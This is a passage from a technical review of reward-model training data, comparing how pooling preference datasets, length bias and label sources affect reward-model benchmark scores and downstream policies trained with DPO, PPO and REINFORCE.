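Having people read two answers and choose one, which is how most preference datasets are made, improved the model by 0.4 points. This may not be a real improvement, since the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points before any curation. Most of the benefit came from giving people guidelines and the means to check facts and run code. That makes sense because about three quarters of the pairs in the pool have a fairly objective winner, and the benchmarks reward correctness.

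Some of the new information must also have come from the language models. A single judge combining all the models used for labelling averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 85.8 of the main 8-billion-parameter reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 was thus partly distilled from much larger models. Filtering by models alone did so much worse partly because it sent a pair to the language models only when the reward model disagreed with the label, and therefore missed wrong labels that the reward model agreed with.

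### Do mixtures beat their best component?

The same study, which had found no gain from modified losses among one family of reward models, also ranked the public datasets. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each dataset or mixture with the same recipe, and another on all of them together. A selection of the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Mixture for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model | 69.4 |
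| Everything combined | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback, as pairs | 68.8 |
| Preference-700K | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 |
| Capybara | 65.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| UltraInteract | 63.5 |
| HelpSteer | 61.7 |

The reward model trained on Preference-700K averaged 0.1 points lower than the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, which is the largest dataset in Preference-700K. The additional 450,000-plus pairs from seven other sources had little effect on the average or on any single benchmark. The largest change was a 2.1-point drop on JudgeBench, which is within the sampling error of about 2.5 points for a test with only 350 pairs.

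Pooling all the public datasets did not give a better reward model. The pooled model scored 0.5 points below the model trained only on the OLMo mixture, one of the datasets in the pool, and did not come first on any of the seven benchmarks. Each model was trained only once, so a half-point gap doesn't show that pooling hurt. But a model trained only on HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 human comparisons, came within 0.7 points of the pooled model.

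Average scores can hide an advantage of pooling. A reward model trained on a broad mixture might be mediocre everywhere and still be the safer choice for a policy that has to answer every kind of request. The model trained on UltraInteract had the highest score on PPE Correctness, a test with verifiable answers in mathematics, code and other subjects, at 64.4, but it scored 47.4 on RewardBench 2, where the model trained on Preference-700K scored 64.0. Pooling protects against that kind of weakness, but so does UltraFeedback by itself, because its prompts already come from half a dozen collections.

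### What a few thousand safety pairs can do

Two mixtures in the ranking come close to a controlled test of coverage. Both are from the RLHFlow project, which also produced Preference-700K. Judging by their names, one has 80,000 pairs including safety data and the other has 78,000 without it. The difference of about 2,000 pairs is too small for quantity to matter much.

| Benchmark | Without safety data | With safety data | Change |
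|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 64.4 | 73.5 | +9.1 |
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 84.9 | +5.7 |
| RMB | 63.4 | 66.8 | +3.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| PPE Preference | 65.8 | 66.2 | +0.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 63.4 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
| JudgeBench | 65.7 | 63.6 | −2.1 |

Only the first four benchmarks have a section on safety or harmlessness, and those are the ones that improved, as expected if the gains came from the mixture's coverage of these topics. The average rose from 66.2 to 68.9, and a developer who reported only that figure could easily have credited the gain to a generally better mixture.

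Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) did something similar on purpose in *OpenGenAlign*. Existing reward models had mostly learned from short chats, and the researchers wanted one that could judge answers based on long documents. They collected 33,000 pairs, a third each from answering questions using web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. OpenAI's o3 compared each pair three times on invented facts, completeness, wordiness and, for the web questions, citations, and the majority verdict determined the preferred response.

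They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 random pairs from Preference-700K, with and without the new data:

| Training data | RewardBench | Long-document test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 general pairs | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| 33,000 long-document pairs | – | 85.9 |
| Both | 86.1 | 86.0 |

The combined model did well on both tests, which neither the model trained on general data alone nor any existing reward model had managed. Zhang and colleagues call their dataset a complementary resource. It does complement the general data in coverage, but there is no sign that either dataset improved what the model learned from the other. On long documents, the combined model was no better than the one trained only on long documents. On RewardBench, the 0.7-point gain is small enough to be chance, and it came mostly from reasoning.

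The total amount of data also rose from 50,000 to 83,000 pairs. A control with 33,000 more pairs from Preference-700K would have been easy to run. It would probably not have closed the 12-point gap on long documents, since the best existing reward model the researchers tested was trained on plenty of general data and scored 78.1 there. But it might well have matched the 0.7-point gain on RewardBench.

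The 12 points also need a caveat, because the same model, o3, labelled both the training data and the test data, under the same instructions to give most weight to invented facts and completeness. The reward model therefore partly learned how o3 applies those instructions. When journalism graduates judged 300 of the pairs, their majority choice matched o3's 81% of the time. The trained reward model matched o3 more often than that on the test set.

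The 50,000-pair baseline scores 85.4 on RewardBench, almost the same as the 85.6 that Liu and colleagues got from all of Preference-700K. The two studies may differ in other details of training, but a random sample of about a fifteenth of the mixture seems to train a reward model almost as well as the whole.

### Human and GPT-4o labels in Chinese

If both sets of labels come from the same sort of prompts, a gain from pooling them can't be due to broader prompt coverage. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) come closest to this case in *CHEEMS*. They collected about 28,000 real Chinese instructions, each with about five answers from various language models. People ranked the answers to 3,260 prompts, which produced 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o compared answers on a larger scale, giving 332,370 comparisons in the finished dataset.

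The human and GPT-4o labels were both sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For the human labels, the researchers used an algorithm that treated the answers in such a loop as tied. For the GPT-4o labels, they trained a reward model on the human comparisons and used it to filter out inconsistent GPT-4o labels. They also balanced the data so that the longer answer did not win too often.

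They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each version and tested the resulting models on the English-language RewardBench and their own Chinese benchmark. The Chinese score averages the share of correct pairs and the share of prompts with every pair correct.

| Training data | RewardBench | Chinese benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 89.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o labels, unprocessed | 82.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o labels, length balanced | 86.5 | 57.1 |
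| GPT-4o labels, filtered | 90.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 91.7 | 63.4 |
| Human and processed GPT-4o labels | 91.9 | 65.7 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that neither subset is sufficient alone. The GPT-4o labels fall short on the Chinese benchmark, and the human labels fall short on RewardBench, probably because there are so few of them. Combining the subsets gives the best score on both benchmarks, but it beats the better subset by only 0.2 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on the Chinese benchmark. The Chinese benchmark has about 2,500 prompts, so a 1-point difference in a single run is weak evidence.

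The human labels also had an advantage on the benchmark, because annotators built it with the same ranking procedure. Still, it is impressive that 37,618 human comparisons beat nearly nine times as many from GPT-4o, even after all the processing. The human and GPT-4o labels evidently reflect somewhat different preferences. In the finished dataset, the answers that GPT-4o preferred are 16% longer than those it rejected, despite the balancing, compared with a 2% difference for the human labels.

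In the GPT-4o rows, filtering the machine labels with a model trained on human comparisons raised the Chinese score by 8.3 points, and adding the human comparisons themselves to the processed set raised it by another 2.3. The 2.3-point gain understates the value of human labels, because the filtered set already contained much of what the annotators knew. Skywork's annotators also had their largest effect indirectly, through the pairs that their labels caused other models to keep, drop or reverse.

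## When does adding a dataset make a reward model worse?

In the Skywork survey, a reward model trained on all the public datasets scored half a point lower than one trained on the best single mixture, a difference that could easily be chance. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a larger drop. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on all 40,476 of its comparisons and on various subsets, and the full set did not give the best score on either of two benchmarks.

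### Four subsets, one base model

| Subset | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Vendor | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | 8.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | 3.6% |

WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations, about a year newer than those on ShareGPT. The STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, the code annotators had worked as software engineers, and the multilingual annotators were fluent in one of 13 languages. Annotators rated the strength of their preferences on the same three-step scale as in HelpSteer2.

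Each reward model was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with Scaled BT for one pass over its data. In RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer in the "Hard" part and the correct answer in the "Easy" part.

| Training data | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| All but multilingual (the English model) | 79.9 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
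| All but general | 77.2 | 91.2 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| All but STEM | 77.1 | 90.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| All but code | 76.6 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 90.6 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| General only | 77.1 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 94.0 | 52.2 | 72.0 |

Adding the multilingual comparisons to the three English subsets lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.4 points and the JudgeBench score by 4.8. Adding 32,000 English comparisons to the multilingual ones also lowered the RM-Bench score, by 3.9 points.

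On RM-Bench, leaving out any one English subset lowered the four-subset model's score by 1.3 to 1.9 points, so only the multilingual subset looks harmful. On JudgeBench, leaving out any one subset raised the score. A conflict between English and multilingual data can't explain this, because three of the four smaller mixtures still contain both. A likelier explanation is that the four-subset model scored low on JudgeBench by chance. The fall from 73.7 to 68.9 is only 17 of the benchmark's 350 pairs. If the two models disagreed on 60 pairs, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 8 pairs.

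Wang and colleagues also searched over three learning rates and a series of checkpoints for each mixture. They did not train any mixture with more than one random seed, so the 4.8 points are suggestive at best.

The multilingual model leads on RM-Bench only because of its chat score, which was 86.2, compared with 75.4 for the English model and 73.6 for the four-subset model. Across the other three categories, the multilingual model averaged 81.1, the English model 81.4 and the four-subset model 80.1. Chat counts for a quarter of the RM-Bench score but has about a tenth of the prompts.

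Wang and colleagues found another case in which a single dataset outperformed mixtures that included it. They trained the same base model on HelpSteer2's comparisons alone and on two popular mixtures, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine HelpSteer2 with other datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2's comparisons scored 77.3 on RM-Bench and 68.6 on JudgeBench, compared with 76.3 and 66.9 for INF-ORM and 73.6 and 64.9 for Skywork. However, the mixtures were built before or without NVIDIA's direct comparisons, so the labels on the shared answers may also differ.

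### The English model prefers longer answers

RM-Bench has three versions of each correct and each wrong answer: concise, longer, and longer with formatting such as headings and bold text. It can therefore directly measure how much style affects a reward model.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Concise | Longer | 59.8 | 78.3 |
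| Concise | Longer, formatted | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| Longer | Longer | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Longer | Longer, formatted | 75.8 | 79.8 |

The English and multilingual models are equally accurate when the answers have the same style. When only the wrong answer gets longer, the English model's accuracy falls by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. Wang and colleagues propose that this difference explains why combining the subsets lowered the scores. They attribute the difference to the training data, where the answers annotators preferred are longer than the rejected ones by a wider margin in the English subsets.

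The four models trained on single subsets support this account. The preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones by the least in the multilingual subset, followed by general, STEM and code, and the models' Easy scores rise in the same order. Their Hard scores fall in nearly the same order, from 80.0 for multilingual to 52.2 for code. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a technical report on a Russian language model, also attributes a reward model's length bias to unbalanced lengths in its preference data.

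Formatting fits the pattern less well. In the multilingual subset, preferred answers have 76% more bold markers than rejected ones. The gaps in bold markers and headings are both larger than in any English subset, yet formatting affects the multilingual model less.

Length bias also explains only half of the result. It explains why English data would hurt a multilingual model on the Hard part, but not why multilingual data would hurt an English model, since data with less length bias should help. Adding multilingual data to the English model did raise its Hard score slightly, from 71.1 to 71.9. But its score for answers in matching styles, where a preference for length should matter little, fell from 85.7 to 84.3. This drop is small enough to be due to chance.

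The English model scored higher on the Hard part than any of the three models trained on its separate subsets, so biases don't simply average out when datasets are pooled.

### Language, vendor, prompts or scale?

The multilingual subset differs from the others in more than language. Its prompts are older than the general and STEM ones and probably easier. A different vendor recruited and trained its annotators. They mostly chose "slightly better", whereas Scale AI's annotators on the English subsets more often chose "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that models' answers to the easier prompts differed less.

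Scaled BT gives milder judgements less weight, so the multilingual comparisons also have less influence on the four-subset model than you would expect from their 20% share of the data.

The experiment varied all these factors together, so it does not separate their effects, but HelpSteer2 helps narrow them down. It shares the multilingual subset's prompt source and mild judgements, but it is in English and Scale AI managed its annotators. The model trained on it scored 91.0 on the Easy part and 64.5 on the Hard part, much like the models trained on the English subsets. So neither old prompts nor mild judgements are enough to produce a model that ignores length. The remaining candidates are the vendor, the language and differences in the models that wrote the answers. Having Translated's annotators compare some of the general subset's English answers would show whether the vendor matters.

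RM-Bench and JudgeBench are also in English, so neither measures performance in other languages, which NVIDIA collected the multilingual data to improve. *mR3* (2025), a study of multilingual reward models, found that models trained only on English led on the English RewardBench but lagged on multilingual benchmarks. A mixture that loses a point on RM-Bench could still be the better choice for training a policy that has to answer in Korean.

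### Why code comparisons did not help with code

The model trained only on code comparisons scored 65.5 on RM-Bench's code category and 54.8 on JudgeBench's. The model trained only on STEM comparisons, about half as many, scored 68.5 and 66.7. Removing the code subset from the full mixture raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1 to 68.4 and left the JudgeBench code score at 71.4. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, so the gap between 54.8 and 66.7 is only five pairs. Still, almost 9,000 comparisons by software engineers should have produced some visible improvement in the code scores.

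Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what counts as good code. They asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed style conventions, as well as whether it worked. Both benchmarks take their code problems from collections where answers are judged only on correctness, and the correct solutions in RM-Bench often have no comments. A reward model trained to give well-documented code higher scores will sometimes rate a documented program with a bug above an uncommented one that works.

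The annotators' short explanations are consistent with this. In the code subset, 38% of explanations mention length or detail, more than in any other subset, and 55% mention correctness, compared with 62% for STEM. The code model also had the highest Easy score and by far the lowest Hard score.

Low scores here don't mean the labels are wrong, since someone maintaining software does want comments. Wang and colleagues suggest that their code subset could complement datasets that focus on correctness, but they don't test this. Combining them would be a good test of complementary data if the benchmark measured both qualities.

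Oddly, the code model had the second-highest overall score on JudgeBench (72.0), because it scored highest on general knowledge. A developer would keep the code data if choosing a mixture by JudgeBench, but would avoid training on it alone if choosing by the Hard part of RM-Bench.

### Generative reward models and the full mixture

Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models on the same subsets.

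| Training data | RM-Bench | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four subsets | 82.7 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| English subsets | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual only | 84.2 | 75.1 | 72.3 |

They conclude that this approach adapts better to the different subsets. The JudgeBench results support this, though the full mixture came first by only 6 pairs out of 350. On RM-Bench, the full mixture came last, 1.5 points behind the multilingual subset alone. Averaging 32 assessments per answer raised all the scores without changing either ranking.

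The choice of data mattered less for the generative models, whose Hard scores span 4 points instead of the 9 between the corresponding BT models. But writing assessments may not be the reason. The generative models started from a 49-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already trained to reason. When Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead, the generative model trained on all four subsets scored only 72.5 on RM-Bench and 53.4 on JudgeBench. The generative models' training reward also depended on how well they predicted each answer's helpfulness rating, which the BT models never received.

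### Reducing the bias and keeping the data

If a dataset's main problem is a preference for length or formatting, dropping the dataset is wasteful, so researchers have tried to correct the reward model instead. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains the reward model to rely less on length. This raised the Hard score to 64.4, more than 16 points above the next-best method, but stronger correction lowered the Easy score.

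*SteerRM* (2026) works on already-trained reward models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to find and suppress the features that respond to formatting. In tests on six reward models, Hard scores improved while Normal and average scores held steady, so Easy scores must have fallen.

A successful correction should lower the Easy score, because the biased model was getting some of those pairs right for the wrong reason. But such methods only work on a bias that someone has identified, and they don't separate padding from detail that users want.

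Another approach is to add data in which style is a poor guide to quality. NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where it continued to pool datasets despite the HelpSteer3 results. The reward model trained on 82,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and in-house sources. For some of the in-house pairs, a stronger language model wrote the bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer. One way to get a bad answer from the stronger model was to give it a slightly different prompt, so that it wrote a polished answer to the wrong question.

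### MORE: a shared reward and a drift for each dataset

The most explicit account of what goes wrong when datasets conflict comes from Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They write the score of a reward model trained on $K$ datasets as

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\,\tilde r_i(x,y),$$

where $r^{*}$ is the part of the reward that all the datasets share, $\tilde r_i$ is the drift that dataset $i$ adds, and $\lambda_i$ is that dataset's influence. The BT loss rewards any increase in the gap between the two scores, so training can enlarge the drifts along with the shared part.

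In ordinary pooling, each dataset's influence is its share of the pairs. Their method, MORE, recalculates the influence for every batch:

1. Draw the same number of pairs from each dataset.
2. For each dataset $i$, calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the BT loss with respect to the weights of the last layer only, which costs very little.
3. Find the weights $\lambda_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ as short as possible.
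4. Update the whole network using each dataset's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a model has only two weights in its last layer, and two datasets have gradients of (1, 3) and (1, −1). The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second. An equal mix gives (1, 1), which still moves the second weight in the first dataset's direction. The shortest mix is a quarter of the first gradient plus three quarters of the second, which gives (1, 0), so only the first weight changes.

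When datasets agree, the same rule can ignore the one the model has more to learn from. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the shortest combination gives the second dataset no weight, even though its gradient is larger.

MORE also can't detect a bias that every dataset shares. In all four subsets of HelpSteer3, the answers annotators prefer are longer on average, so a preference for length would count as part of $r^{*}$. At most, MORE might reduce the extra preference for length in the code subset.

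Zeng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of comparisons: the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, Open Assistant, WebGPT (answers based on web searches) and OpenAI's summaries. They compared it with ordinary pooling and with five separate models, each tested only on its own dataset. Accuracy here is the average over the five test sets:

| Base model | Separate models | Pooled | MORE |
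|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

Pooling lowered the smallest model's average score by almost 3 points but did not lower the averages of the two largest. Zeng and colleagues infer that a larger network has the capacity to learn several sets of preferences at once. At 13 billion parameters, however, pooling still lowered scores by about 1 point on each half of HH-RLHF, while raising the WebGPT score by 4.9 points. A 70-billion-parameter model should have even more capacity, so a lack of it probably does not explain the losses in HelpSteer3.

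MORE mainly improved calibration and made little difference to accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives the answer it rates higher an 80% chance of being preferred in a group of pairs, but ranks only 70% of them correctly, its error for that group is 10 points. At 7 billion parameters, the average error across groups was 3.3 points for separate models, 5.7 for pooling and 4.6 for MORE. At 13 billion parameters, MORE's advantage over pooling shrank to 0.6 points.

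Better calibration is useful if a developer relies on the size of score gaps, and Zeng and colleagues found that policies trained with the better-calibrated reward models also performed better. But a developer can correct general overconfidence much more simply by dividing every score by a constant chosen on held-out pairs, and the study doesn't compare MORE with this method. MORE also doesn't correct wrong labels, and it can't identify which side of a conflict is right.

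### Annotators who differ in reliability

A dataset can also do harm because its annotators are less careful. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward for everyone but let the annotators follow it more or less closely. The chance that an annotator with traits $x$ prefers answer A to answer B becomes

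$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k(x)\,(r_A-r_B)\big),$$

where $k(x)$ is the annotator's estimated reliability. A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary BT model. For a score gap of 1, a reliability of 2 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 73% to 88%, and an annotator with a reliability of 0 is guessing. A negative value means that the annotator tends to choose the worse answer.

Doubling every reliability and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fix the effect of one trait to set the scale. They then alternate between improving the reward while holding the reliabilities constant and improving the reliabilities while holding the reward constant. Neither step has false minima on its own, but the joint problem can. They prove that the procedure approaches the true values if it starts close enough to them and the data are varied enough.

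The method was applied to PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Converting the ratings produced 42,306 comparisons, which were used to fit a linear reward on top of a frozen 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Estimated reliability depended on traits such as age, education, religion and experience with language models. It was clearly higher for people aged 55 to 64 and people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline groups. Fluent English made almost no difference.

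The method also gives a margin of error for each reward. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the model had little basis for choosing between them. An ordinary reward model would have ranked the first one higher without indicating this uncertainty. In tests that selected the best of several answers, a separate reward model usually rated answers chosen by the lower end of the interval slightly higher than those chosen by the score itself.

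For combined datasets, a developer could add the vendor or the dataset as a trait. Training would then give less weight to a carelessly labelled source and could account for differences in how consistently two groups of annotators choose. Adding the trait would not help with differences in taste. Suppose two groups both prefer correct answers, but one likes long answers and the other short ones. Multiplying a single reward by a constant can weaken or reverse all of a group's preferences, but it can't reverse only the one about length.

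The method may also mistake a minority opinion for unreliability, because the choices of an annotator who consistently values something most others don't will match the shared reward poorly. The PRISM results can't show whether older people judge more carefully or just agree more with the average annotator.

### Keeping conflicting preferences apart

When two datasets reflect different but legitimate preferences, no single ranking can match both. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models, called experts, and a router that weights them for each case. This predicted preferences more robustly than a single model, but it was tested in simulated robot control, not on language. The router also has to infer which preference applies from the case itself, and a prompt often doesn't show whether the user wants a short answer.

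Alternatively, the developer can decide after training. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reads a few example preferences along with the answers it scores. Raising the share of examples that favoured answering a request over refusing it made the model more accurate on RM-Bench prompts that a policy should answer and less accurate on those it should refuse. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, some mixes of examples gave high accuracy on both. With Llama-3.2-3B, the trade-off was sharper.

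## Do better benchmark scores lead to better trained language models?

Most of the evidence on combining datasets is benchmark scores for reward models. But developers build reward models to train language models, so a dataset that raises a score is only worth adding if the language model improves too. Whether it does depends on how well the benchmarks measure reward models and on how much of a reward model's accuracy carries over into training.

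### How RewardBench flatters some reward models

NVIDIA selected the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by their RewardBench scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published the following year, dropped the benchmark. By then, the best reward models scored above 95%, which left little room to tell them apart. A reward model could also get the mathematics items right without checking the arithmetic, because the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the marker "# Answer".

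GPT-4 also supplied the labels for some of the hard chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they compared their two-stage model (94.1 overall, including ExPO) with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (93.8 overall). Skywork's model led by 5.7 points on hard chat, but the lead was very uneven:

| Hard chat subset | Source of labels | NVIDIA | Skywork | Difference |
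|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

Skywork's model was ahead by 26 prompts, 23 of them in the subsets with GPT-4 labels. Its training data included OffsetBias, a dataset with GPT-4 judgements, so Wang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. The GPT-4 subsets may also contain kinds of trap that Skywork's data happened to cover.

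If the two models had tied on those subsets, NVIDIA's overall lead would have been about 1.6 points instead of 0.3. But NVIDIA's model may have benefited from a flaw elsewhere, since it led by 2 points on reasoning, the category with the boxed answers. Biases of this size exceed the 0.7 points that the second stage of training added.

Liu and colleagues checked whether RewardBench scores agree with newer benchmarks. Across 31 open reward models the correlation was positive, but above a RewardBench score of about 80, higher scores did not reliably go with better results on the other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench and the older RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.9, yet the older model averaged 2 points higher on the study's six other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent.

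Scores on the newer benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) tested several judges, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored highest, with 97.6 on RewardBench, 92.3 on RM-Bench, 87.6 on RewardBench 2 and 76.4 on JudgeBench. When RM-Bench came out in 2024, the best model scored about 70.

### The two-stage model on RM-Bench

NVIDIA's two-stage model did much worse on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. On the hard items, where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting, Wang and colleagues measured 48.0% accuracy and Liu and colleagues 47.8%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On the easy items, where style favours the correct answer, both teams measured 92.2%. The model's scores evidently depended heavily on style, which its RewardBench results had not shown.

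A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's comparisons alone later scored 64.5% on the hard items. This model did not go through ExPO, and it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a newer version of the Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that NVIDIA had used for the two-stage model. Because of these differences, the score doesn't show that the ratings stage did harm.

Other reward models give an idea of how much the base model matters. Skywork's set of preference pairs has served as training data for at least four:

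| Base model | Hard items |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.3 |

The Gemma-2-9B result comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which trained the model as a baseline for studying reward-model bias. All four models were trained on the same data, but their scores span 21 points. The models differ in size and training settings as well as base model.

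INF-ORM is a closer comparison because both versions have 70 billion parameters. The original, built on Llama 3.1, scored 54.0% on the hard items. NVIDIA's version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on the same dataset, scored 64.5%. If the newer base model and NVIDIA's training settings added those roughly 10 points, they could also account for well over half of the 16.5-point gap between NVIDIA's own two models. The ratings stage, ExPO and choosing checkpoints by RewardBench score might explain the rest.

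NVIDIA could narrow this down with little compute by running RM-Bench on the ratings-only model and on the two-stage model before ExPO. To test the recipe itself, it would have to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with and without the ratings stage.

### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE

Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three algorithms. DPO, which needs no reward model, trains the policy $\pi$ directly on pairs of existing answers with the loss

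$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

which makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the other answer $y_l$. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy.

In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, and a separate value model predicts those scores. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the prediction and less likely if it scored below, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

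REINFORCE, an older algorithm, has no value model. In NVIDIA's version the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's score $r_i$ counts relative to the average of the other three:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

Scores of −3, −5, −6 and −6 give values of 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change these values. This suits a BT reward model, whose zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, while PPO's value model has to learn the typical score for each prompt. Both algorithms also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

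### The policies in HelpSteer2-Preference

PPO and REINFORCE both used rewards from the two-stage model with ExPO. The main test was Arena Hard, which has 500 difficult user prompts, more than half about coding. A GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 works similarly on 805 simpler prompts and corrects for answer length.

| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean answer length, characters |
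|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO, regular loss | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

(The lengths are for answers to a third benchmark, MT Bench.)

Policies trained with PPO and REINFORCE using the same reward model scored 26.4 points apart on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE was much better at raising the reward, and they suspect that errors in PPO's value model limited PPO. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many answers per step. Whatever the cause, the choice of algorithm made far more difference than any change of data or reward model in the study.

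The 85.0 was the top Arena Hard score at the time, above GPT-4o's 79.3. Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the judge was a weaker model than those it judged. On tests with known answers, the REINFORCE policy's scores changed little. General knowledge went from 82.2 to 82.4, school mathematics from 91.6 to 90.9 and coding from 80.5 to 83.5. The training did not damage these abilities, but most of the 29-point gain on Arena Hard must reflect something these tests don't measure.

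In two further experiments, a DPO policy trained on the annotators' comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena Hard, while one trained on comparisons derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 47.7. The difference on AlpacaEval 2 was larger (40.4 to 32.6) and well outside the sampling error. This is better evidence for collecting comparisons directly than the small differences on RewardBench.

But neither dataset raised the Arena Hard score above the starting model's 55.7, so the comparisons' advantage on that test was only a smaller drop. The comparisons had also passed a strict filter for agreement between annotators, which may explain part of their advantage. And since no DPO policy was trained on both kinds of label, the experiment can't show that they complement each other.

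The other experiment replaced the reward model in PPO with an older NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, and the Arena Hard score fell from 58.6 to 49.3. Wang and colleagues take this as further support for purpose-collected comparisons, but the older reward model was also built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and predicted all five attributes. The policy trained with it had one round of PPO instead of two, because a second round didn't help. The ratings-only model from the two-stage recipe would have been a much closer match.

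### The best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA trained three policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same REINFORCE method but different reward models. One used the English model, one the multilingual model and one the older two-stage model.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | Arena Hard | WildBench | Answer length on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
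| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| English | 79.9 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Older two-stage | 70.7 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |
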